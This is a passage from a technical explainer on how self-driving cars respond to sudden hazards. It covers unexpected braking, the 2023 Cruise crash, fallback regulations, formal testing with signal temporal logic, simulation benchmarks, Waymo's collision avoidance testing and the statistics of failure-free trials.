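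The absence of collisions is less surprising once the distances are worked out. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds decelerates at an average of 3.4 m/s², and a follower who holds speed gets 6.7 metres closer in that time. At 70 mph, a driver keeping a two-second gap starts 63 metres back and has plenty of room. A driver who starts ten metres back would have 3.3 metres left after the two seconds and be closing at 6.7 metres per second.

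Tesla's drivers also limited the consequences, typically by pressing the accelerator to override the braking, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do that. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software changes aimed at the problem in early 2022, but complaints to NHTSA also rose and fell with publicity, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often the cars braked.

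In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 500 Zoox vehicles after two of the company's Highlanders braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them, causing minor injuries, according to Claims Journal. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to change their braking with a software update. NHTSA later closed the inquiry because it was satisfied that the update had solved the problem, 凤凰网 reports.

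The other inquiry, into Freightliner trucks with automatic emergency braking, began in May 2023 and was still open in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The 18 complaints in the inquiry include cases of trucks stopping completely in a traffic lane with nothing ahead.

Regulators, like engineers, must trade misses against false alarms. A US rule will require automatic emergency braking on new cars at speeds up to 90 mph. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, current systems had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A manufacturer can reduce these misses by letting the system brake on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. The agency is therefore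 also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

### What rear-end crashes reveal

Favarò and colleagues found in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017) that rear-end collisions were the most common type in the state's early reports of crashes involving automated test cars. The sample was only 26 crashes, and the cars have changed a great deal since.

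Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. Even if needless braking had preceded all 78 crashes, it would have led to fewer than one per million miles.

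Less severe crashes are much more common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 public-road crashes with automation engaged and estimates, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. An analyst who counts only serious crashes will therefore miss most of the minor collisions that sudden braking might cause.

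A crash report also rarely shows whether the braking was necessary. The driver behind is usually at fault under the law, and also under RSS if the car in front brakes within the assumed limit. An automated car could therefore brake repeatedly for objects that aren't there and never be found at fault. To find out whether its braking contributed to a crash, an investigator needs the sensor data from before the crash and needs to know whether the system would have braked if it had perceived the same scene correctly.

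### Responses short of full braking

The car can also respond to weak evidence with a weak action and respond more strongly if the evidence grows. It can release the accelerator, brake lightly, or brake fully.

The table below compares these responses for a car travelling at 50 km/h that needs one more second to tell whether a hazard is real. The car then brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² if the hazard is real, or holds its reduced speed if it is false. The last column assumes a following car with the same initial speed that brakes at 4 m/s², starting 1.5 seconds after the first car begins to slow.

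| Response in the first second | Distance to stop if the hazard is real | Gap the follower needs if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 m | None |
| Release the accelerator (1 m/s²) | 25.3 m | 1.1 m |
| Light braking (2 m/s²) | 23.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Full braking (7 m/s²) | 13.8 m | 13.1 m |

Light braking saves 4.7 metres if the hazard is real and requires little response from the vehicle behind if it isn't. But full braking saves almost three times as much, so a system can't always start gently. Uber's system in Tempe did neither during its one-second wait.

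The cost calculation extends to several responses. Let $F$ be what a response costs whether or not the hazard is real, and $H$ the harm that remains if it is real. Full braking is better than light braking when

$$p\,(H_{\text{light}}-H_{\text{full}})>F_{\text{full}}-F_{\text{light}}.$$

Suppose that, if a danger is real, doing nothing leads to 100 units of harm, light braking to 60 and full braking to none. With nobody behind, light braking itself adds 0.1 units of harm and full braking adds 1. The car should then brake lightly when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 0.25%, and fully when it exceeds 1.5%. With a close follower, braking might add 0.2 and 6 units instead, which raises the thresholds to 0.5% and 9.7%. The car should now brake only lightly for the bicycle, whose probability is 9%, although full braking would have been right if the only alternative had been to carry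 on.

Swerving needs stronger evidence than braking because a mistake can be much worse. In the example above, the speed difference is 25 km/h or less when a follower hits a car after one second of full braking. If a car swerves into an oncoming one and both are travelling at 50 km/h, the speed difference is 100 km/h. Swerving also depends on correctly judging that the space beside the hazard is free. In the Las Vegas crash, Zoox's robotaxi steered away based on a confident but wrong prediction about the other driver.

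Braking and steering at the same time divides the tyres' grip between the two. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total, braking at 5 m/s² leaves 4.9 m/s² for steering. Moving two metres sideways then takes 0.90 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds without braking.

One advantage of swerving late is the extra time to check that the hazard is still there. At 50 km/h, the last moment to steer two metres round a stationary obstacle comes about 0.2 seconds after the last moment to brake. A system that measures ten times a second gets about two more measurements in that time. It can start braking on the weaker evidence and swerve only if it still detects the hazard, although it must ease off the brakes to steer with full grip.

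### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published Exponent's technical analysis in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

The Bolt braked just before the collision but had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by the time it hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

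Exponent found that the system had misjudged where the pedestrian was and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact rather than stay where it was. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. When the car finally stopped, it had still not identified the person beneath it. It stopped because it registered abnormal wheel speeds and treated them as a vehicle fault.

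The emergency therefore included at least three sudden changes in what the system perceived: the pedestrian appeared in the lane, the car hit something, and a wheel began to behave strangely. The system responded to each, but it misinterpreted the second and treated the third only as a mechanical problem. Each correction put the car in a new situation, which the system had to interpret while the person was too close or too low for most of its sensors.

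After an impact, failing to see a person can be evidence of danger. Suppose the system knows that it has hit somebody and gives a 30% chance that the person is under the car and a 70% chance that they are lying clear of it. If the sensors would overlook someone underneath 90% of the time, but someone lying clear only 5% of the time, seeing nobody raises the probability that the person is underneath to

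$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.05}\approx 89\%.$$

A tracker that deletes objects it can no longer detect would reach the opposite conclusion.

Even a small chance that someone is underneath the car is enough reason not to move, because moving may kill that person, while staying put unnecessarily only blocks a lane until somebody checks. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The second response was therefore inadequate by the standard of a competent and careful driver, whatever an assessor decides about the first. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

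Engineers designed the pull-over response, so the crash is not evidence about RL, but RL training can leave a similar gap. Many simulators end the episode at a collision, so a policy trained in one never practises how to respond in the next few seconds. Developers can let episodes continue after an impact and penalise the policy for moving the car while anyone may be under or against it. Alternatively, they can hand control to a fixed rule that keeps the car still.

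### When stopping is not safe

Pulling over is one form of fallback. Regulators long used the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which a fallback ends. The new UN texts use a weaker term, "mitigated risk condition", since the risk isn't minimal when a car is stopped in a traffic lane.

Stopping can create a new hazard. A car that stops just beyond a bend on a fast road leaves the next driver little time to react, and one that stops on a level crossing may be in the way of a train. The car can also brake too hard. According to Mogg, some of the abrupt braking in Zoox's test fleet came from "nogo" events, in which an internal fault shuts down the whole automated system.

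A May 2026 amendment to the draft UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 set a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback in two rows of a table in Annex 5, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An earlier draft had the figure in square brackets, which usually means negotiators have not yet agreed on it. One GlobalAutoRegs summary calls the figure a threshold, and the site's summary of the June amendments refers to deceleration limits.

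The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, uses the same figure. The vehicle should aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the 2022 text.

A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 14 metres at 7 m/s². The gentler braking is reasonable when a sensor fails on a clear road, but it would be a poor response to a child in front of the car. The EU text has separate rules for such emergencies, which call for braking or evasive steering to avoid a collision.

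Braking at 4 m/s² may still be too hard for some passengers. In ordinary driving, the EU text limits vehicles with standing or unrestrained occupants to 2.4 m/s² of combined braking and cornering, with a rate of change of at most 5 m/s³. It allows more in an emergency. At 2.4 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes 40 metres. A shuttle in fallback may therefore brake much harder than it normally does, even though its standing passengers are no better prepared.

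The UN rules largely let the developer choose where the vehicle stops. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway first, or drive to the nearest parking space.

This flexibility makes sense, because the best place to stop depends on what has failed. A car that has lost one side camera on a motorway can probably reach the next exit using its other sensors, but a car that can't locate the person it has just hit shouldn't move. The EU text does not make this distinction clear. After a crash, it requires the system to aim to stop and then to aim to perform a fallback manoeuvre, which elsewhere in the text ends "in the safest possible place". A developer could read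 that as support for stopping and then pulling over, as the Cruise car did. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until self-checks or a human operator confirm that it is in a safe state, but a self-check of the computers and brakes won't detect a pedestrian trapped under the car.

Authorities may also hear little about fallbacks that go badly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a conflict on the way there or a stop in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. Under those terms, a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway and narrowly avoids a pile-up has completed its fallback successfully. Another paper from that month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says the drafting group had not fully explored how different types of system would handle a fallback, and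 recommends leaving the explanation to the next phase of work.

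## Testing reactions before deployment

Developers try to find bad reactions before a car carries passengers. There are too many test drives for people to watch, so a computer has to evaluate most of them, which requires an exact definition of "react in time". Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measurements that change over time, can provide one.

### A requirement that a computer can check

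Suppose a car must respond within $\tau$ seconds whenever a hazard appears. In STL this becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{hazard}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}\,\text{response}\big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means at every moment of the drive, and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}$ ("eventually") means at some moment in the next $\tau$ seconds. The arrow means "if, then". The tester has to define "hazard" and "response" in measurable terms. For example, a hazard might exist when the required deceleration $a_{\text{req}}$ is above 2 m/s², and a response might be an actual deceleration $a$ of at least 4 m/s².

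STL also gives each drive a robustness score, which measures by how much the drive passes or fails:

$$\rho=\min_{t}\ \max\Big(2-a_{\text{req}}(t),\ \max_{t\le t'\le t+\tau}a(t')-4\Big).$$

At any moment, the requirement holds if there is no hazard or if a strong enough response follows, so the score for that moment is the larger of the two margins. The drive's score is the lowest score at any moment. The drive passes if this score is positive and fails if it is negative.

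In this example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s. At 0.25 seconds, a child steps out 15 metres ahead and stops. The car begins to brake at 0.5 seconds, and its braking rises evenly to 6 m/s² at 1.0 seconds. The table gives this drive's scores for $\tau=0.5$ seconds.

| Time | Required deceleration | Actual braking | Hardest braking in the next 0.5 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
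| 0.25 s | 3.3 m/s² | 0 | 3 m/s² | −1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 m/s² | 0 | 6 m/s² | +2 |
| 0.75 s | 4.6 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | +2 |
| 1.0 s | 4.7 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | +2 |

The drive scores −1 and fails, because half a second after the child appeared the car was braking 1 m/s² too gently. With $\tau=0.75$ seconds, the same drive scores +2 and passes. The car stops 1.7 metres short of the child either way, so this formula tests only how promptly the car reacted. A tester needs a second formula for collisions and a third for false alarms, since a car that brakes constantly would pass this one.

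The tester should also start timing the reaction when the simulator's true positions show a hazard, not when the car's own perception does. In Uber's Tempe crash, timing from when the system identified the hazard would have started the clock only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The formula needs only a recording of the drive, so a regulator can apply it even if the company lets no outsider inspect the policy. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) did this with policies trained by PPO for a Mario Kart racing game and a small wheeled robot. One rule, which had the same form as the formula above, required a kart that left the track to be back on it within 60 time steps. Only 8% of the first policy's 100 runs satisfied the rule. After the designers increased the penalty for staying off the track, 99% did. The worst score was −19 both before and after, so the remaining failure was as severe as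 the worst earlier one. For the robot, the share of runs that satisfied a rule against lingering near obstacles rose from 45% to 67%. The method scores only the runs the tester supplies, and the study did not search for rare events.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) applies rules of this kind while a vehicle is driving, including traffic laws that require a response within a set time. The program learns from recorded drives how often one type of situation leads to another. It then estimates the probability that the current drive will stay within the rules, and raises an alert when that probability falls too low. At a setting that produced no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. Such early warnings are possible only when the danger develops through situations the program has learned to recognise. They are not possible when a child runs out from behind a van,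 and the monitor adds about 100 ms of computation.

Real requirements also conflict. If a tester combines them all in one formula, a late turn signal makes it false just as a collision does. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) instead gives each rule its own measure of violation, such as the energy of an impact, and ranks the rules where a ranking makes sense. A car may then break a minor rule to keep a more important one.

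### Making something sudden happen

Most ordinary driving would never test these formulas, so testers have to create the sudden changes. The most direct way is to describe a conflict with a few parameters and vary them. For a cut-in, these might be the gap, the difference in speed, the sideways speed, the braking rate and the road grip. Ten values for each give 100,000 combinations. For a pedestrian who runs out from behind a van, the important parameters are the running speed, the distance to the car's path and how long the pedestrian is visible.

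Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, used this method in the CARLA simulator on a left turn across oncoming traffic. They tested 11 time gaps between oncoming cars, three times each, first by changing the cars' speed and then by changing their spacing. They measured the gaps that actually occurred and labelled each as either usable or requiring the agent to wait. The learned driving agents rarely waited, even those that reliably stopped when parked cars blocked the road. An agent can therefore learn to stop for an obstacle without learning to judge when a moving one will arrive.

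Testing reactions to sudden changes that begin inside the system requires fault injection. The tester leaves the simulated road alone and corrupts what the car perceives, for instance by deleting a pedestrian for half a second, changing a label or adding an object that isn't there. The tester then runs the same scene with and without the error to measure how much harm it did. Grabowsky and colleagues tested their policy this way by erasing vehicles from its input image. Chandra Shekar (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, combines both methods by including perception uncertainty among the parameters of emergency-braking scenarios, and measures the severity of any collision that still occurs.

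A grid of parameters can miss a failure that lies between its points. Search methods look for failures directly by using the result of one run to choose the next. In adaptive stress testing, which engineers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, an RL agent controls the disturbances $x_t$ and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to a collision.}$$

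An early experiment without a probability term illustrates why the term matters. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) let an RL agent attack Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The agent earned 100 points for a collision and smaller rewards for a short time to collision. When it controlled the weather, it chose fog so dense that Apollo could not read the traffic light and stopped. When it controlled only another car's speed, it let that car leave Apollo's path. Apollo then marked the car as something to ignore, and the agent reversed it into a collision. Both weaknesses are real, but the experiment doesn't show how often either would matter on a road.

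To estimate how often, testers can make rare events common and then correct for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. If $p$ is the real distribution of scenarios and $q$ the one used in the test, each failure counts with weight $p/q$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{failure}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

Suppose someone steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000, and the car hits 1% of those people. The failure rate is then one in a million vans, and estimating it to within about 10% would take some 100 million ordinary runs. If the tester puts a pedestrian behind every second van and gives each collision a weight of 0.0002, about 20,000 runs give the same precision. Cho and Behl cite earlier researchers who used an adaptive version of this method to estimate the probability of an accident in simulated traffic. The estimate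 depends on the assumed frequency of pedestrians, however. If people really step out from behind one van in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs will not correct it.

### Why the scene has to respond

Recordings of real drives are plentiful and realistic, but replaying one can't test a reaction because, as in open-loop training, the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next. If the human driver braked for a cut-in and the policy chooses to hold its speed, the next frame still shows the gap opening, so the policy is never exposed to the results of its mistake.

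Letting the tested car move solves only part of the problem, because replayed people don't respond to what it does. Wongpiromsarn notes that a waiting pedestrian becomes more likely to cross when a car slows near a crosswalk, but a replayed pedestrian crosses or stays put regardless. In a replayed left turn, an oncoming driver may yield to a car that is no longer there, and a replayed driver behind can run into a car that brakes harder than the original did.

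Some tests that developers call closed-loop still work this way. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a challenge in AlpaSim, which renders reconstructions of real scenes from the tested car's current position, while all other road users follow the recording. One entry, described in *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), discards candidate paths that are likely to end in a collision. The challenge can test whether such a filter avoids a car on a fixed course, but not whether it copes with a driver who changes course in response to the tested car.

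Other vehicles can follow a fixed course if the tester wants to know whether a car can avoid a crash without their help. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, built from 14 recorded drives. A neural renderer produced new camera images as the tested car moved. The researchers inserted another vehicle that would collide with the car after about four seconds if the car did nothing. This vehicle was stationary in the lane, oncoming or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

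The tests covered two end-to-end networks trained by imitation, UniAD and VAD, and a simple rule that used the networks' own perception and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The "corrected" rows show results with an added step that shifts the planned path away from predicted obstacles.

| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
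|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule, VAD's perception | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

The networks could detect the other vehicle. UniAD did so 83% to 98% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 metres, and the braking rule, using the same kind of information, avoided nearly every stationary vehicle. Yet judging by its scores, UniAD seems to have hardly reacted. A run earns 5 points without a collision and otherwise up to 4, depending on how much the car reduced the impact speed. Uncorrected UniAD averaged 0.10 against oncoming vehicles, and the 1.6% of runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that. The same network had done well on ordinary recorded driving. The correction step helped but sometimes pushed the path to the wrong side, so that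 the car steered into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that a later model scored 2.38 against oncoming vehicles, higher than corrected VAD's 1.44 but still less than half of the maximum.

Bench2Drive, which has become the standard closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, tests networks in CARLA on 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's score can reflect driving that the network did not do. The benchmark's controller often overrides the network's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. If the network plans a sharp swerve round an obstacle, the controller may instead make a gentler turn that leads into the obstacle.

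On a ten-route subset, UniAD scored 53.42 out of 100 with this controller and 19.76 without the override, while VAD's score barely changed. A program that followed the route at a constant 5 m/s without using any sensor data scored 48.57 and completed two of the ten routes successfully, compared with three each for UniAD and VAD. A respectable score on these routes is therefore poor evidence that a car reacts to anything. The benchmark's comfort score is also flawed because it counts comfortable seconds rather than metres, so a car that gets stuck accumulates a good score.

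Bulat and colleagues found that the driving score can also reward the wrong reaction. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. In one set of tests, two parked cars left a gap too narrow for the agent's car. An agent called SimLingo hit them in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2, while TFv6, another learned agent, stopped every time and averaged 39.1. Stopping was correct, but it lowered the score by ending the route early.

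Their replacement, decision accuracy, averages two rates: how often an agent passes cleanly when it can, and how often it stops or waits when it should. An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. A rule-based expert reached 0.74, while TFv6, the highest-scoring learned agent, reached 0.60. Because CARLA can give different results even with the same random seed, the researchers repeated their runs and reported the point where each agent's behaviour changed as a range. If a benchmark runs each route only once, a higher score may reflect luck rather than a better reaction.

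### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, which SAE published in an updated version in 2026, is the most detailed public account of how a robotaxi company tests reactions. It covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or steering. Waymo prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix with more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved pedestrians or cyclists.

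Waymo started with scenarios from its earlier service in suburban Chandler, Arizona. It then compared Chandler with San Francisco to find what was missing. Its cars met groups of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco, so it added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. It also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Crash databases and recordings of near-crashes supplied other scenarios and realistic speeds.

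Staff act out many of the scenes on a closed track, at a safe distance from the car. Waymo then alters the recorded positions and speeds in simulation to make the conflict urgent. Engineers create scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as high-speed crossings, entirely by computer. The final evaluation takes place only in simulation, as the 2026 abstract of *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* confirms.

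The scenarios fall into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, Waymo's system must have no more collisions and no higher risk of serious injury than NIEON, the company's simulated attentive driver. Waymo focuses on scenarios of medium difficulty, because those in which NIEON always or never crashes don't help distinguish good reactions from bad ones. NIEON has an advantage over real people because the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result.

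Waymo reports that its system met the standard for both collisions and serious injuries, but gives no collision counts for the groups. Waymo also checked its scenario set against 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision. The set did not cover 106 of these events (25%), and Waymo added scenarios for them. Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

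**Simulating what would have happened.** Those 419 predictions came from counterfactual simulation, which reruns an event with one thing changed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) had used it to work out what Waymo's cars would have done if their test drivers had not taken over. Over 6.1 million miles in 2019, the cars had 18 real contacts, and the simulations added 29 more.

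Scanlon and colleagues applied the technique to crashes involving human drivers, starting with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use its work, reconstructed the 91 crashes that had enough records and happened on roads that had not changed since. The researchers then excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles or happened on roads that were unmapped or too fast for Waymo's service, which left 72. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which set its own speed as it approached the scene.

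In 39 simulations, Waymo's system replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Three of these were unavoidable collisions from behind, and in 20 the system avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre. In the remaining 16 conflicts, it prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury in these 16 conflicts, and NIEON removed 84%.

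The difference in collisions comes from only two conflicts. If both drivers were equally good and chance decided each conflict, the same driver would do better in both half the time. The injury results are stronger evidence. NIEON crashed in six conflicts, all with a vehicle turning left, and Waymo's system had a lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact.

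In one case, NIEON's simulated crash carried a higher risk of injury than the real crash, which was fatal, because NIEON took over at the speed Waymo's software had chosen. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit, so NIEON reached the crash at a slightly higher speed.

SAE published the study in April 2026, but its results match those in Waymo's 2022 preprint. The results therefore probably describe software from 2022 or earlier, not the software in cars now on the road.

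Waymo writes the driving software, the simulator and the reference driver, NIEON, and it selects the scenarios. It can make the test harder or easier by changing NIEON's response time. It sets a stricter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, and says it tightens both as the system improves. Its 2022 account does not give the values. Waymo now uses ReD for this purpose, so the standard has changed.

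This control doesn't make the results wrong, but some of Waymo's choices leave out harm that a regulator might want to count. The collision figures exclude impacts to the rear of the car, impacts while it is standing still, and later crashes with vehicles outside the original conflict, such as when the car swerves into the next lane. A system would pass even if it avoided a car cutting in by braking so hard that the driver behind hit it. A regulator could repeat the evaluation with its own scenarios and a fixed response time for the reference driver, and count every collision that follows.

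### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a policy passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a run would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about $3/n$. The 1.5% limit for Lecerf and colleagues' 200 successful left turns is $3/200$. To show that a car fails in fewer than one cut-in per 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 cut-ins without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

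The trials must be independent. If a tester runs 30 scenes 100 times each with tiny variations, and every repeat of a scene turns out the same way, the test effectively has 30 trials rather than 3,000, so the limit is 10% rather than 0.1%.

The trials must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. Three thousand successes with drivers who cut in smoothly don't show how often the policy fails when drivers cut in and then brake. Waymo chose its scenarios for variety and difficulty and did not weight them by how often they occur, so they don't support a $3/n$ limit on the failure rate on the road, and Waymo doesn't use them to estimate a crash rate. A search that finds no failure doesn't support a $3/n$ limit either, because each trial depends on the earlier ones.

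RL developers break the rule if they retrain a policy after each failure and test it again on the same scenarios. The policy will eventually pass them all, perhaps because it has learned those scenarios. The limit applies only to scenarios that played no part in training or in choosing between versions, and each new version needs its own trials. Waymo uses a finite set of scenarios because releases are hard to compare if each one faces different scenarios. It uses other simulations to search for unknown failures.

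### Simulators, test tracks and roads

All these numbers come from a simulated car, and they apply to a real one only if the simulator is accurate in the last second or two before an impact, when simulators tend to be least reliable. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that UniAD detected objects equally well in real and rendered images of ordinary driving. But their renderer produced visible errors when objects came very close, and it couldn't render pedestrians. Their model of the car also had no delays, tyre friction or suspension, so a planner could pass by braking in a way that no real car could.

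Waymo's simulator includes more of these effects. It runs recorded or simulated sensor data through the real perception software and gives each software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. The modules rarely all run that slowly at once, so the total delay is usually longer in simulation than on the road. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision results for each group of scenarios nearly always varied by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group.

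Repeatable results can still be wrong, so before each launch Waymo also stages about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft dummies. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at any given time. This guards against a simulator that makes the car look safer overall than it is. However, the totals can agree even if the simulator wrongly predicts a collision in one scene and misses a real one in another. The check also does not cover high-speed conflicts with other vehicles, because the dummies stand in only for pedestrians and cyclists.

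Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so they can show that a simulator is wrong about a reaction. They overturned the simulation ranking of Luo and colleagues' models. Similarly, Sakano and colleagues' robot turned more often on a real floor than in its simulator. But track tests can't supply enough runs to replace simulation. Luo and colleagues ran only five track trials per model, so even a perfect record would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 45%.

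Driving on public roads tests a policy on the events it will actually face, including those nobody thought to simulate. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in four cities. Cars can avoid crashes by staying out of conflicts as well as by reacting well in them, so this figure can't show how good the reactions are. It was also measured after deployment, when passengers and pedestrians had already been exposed to the risk.

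Road miles provide little evidence about any one rare emergency. Waymo's figures, quoted by IIHS, show that its cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. If a certain kind of emergency had caused no serious injury over that distance, the $3/n$ rule would only limit the rate of such injuries to one per 13 million miles. Outsiders can't do even this calculation for most other companies, because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage.

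The three kinds of evidence are more useful in combination. Road driving can show how often each type of conflict $i$ occurs per mile, $f_i$. Simulation, checked on a track, can estimate the probability $p_i$ that the car fails in it. The expected number of collisions per mile is then

$$\sum_i f_i\,p_i.$$

Suppose a car meets a cut-in every 1,000 miles and a hidden pedestrian every 100,000. Running 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure puts an upper limit of one per million miles on the estimated rate of cut-in collisions. Hidden pedestrians are 100 times rarer, so 30 trials without a failure give the same limit for pedestrian collisions. If those collisions are more likely to kill, many more than 30 trials are needed. The calculation leaves out any conflict missing from the list, and such conflicts made up one in four events in Waymo's review.
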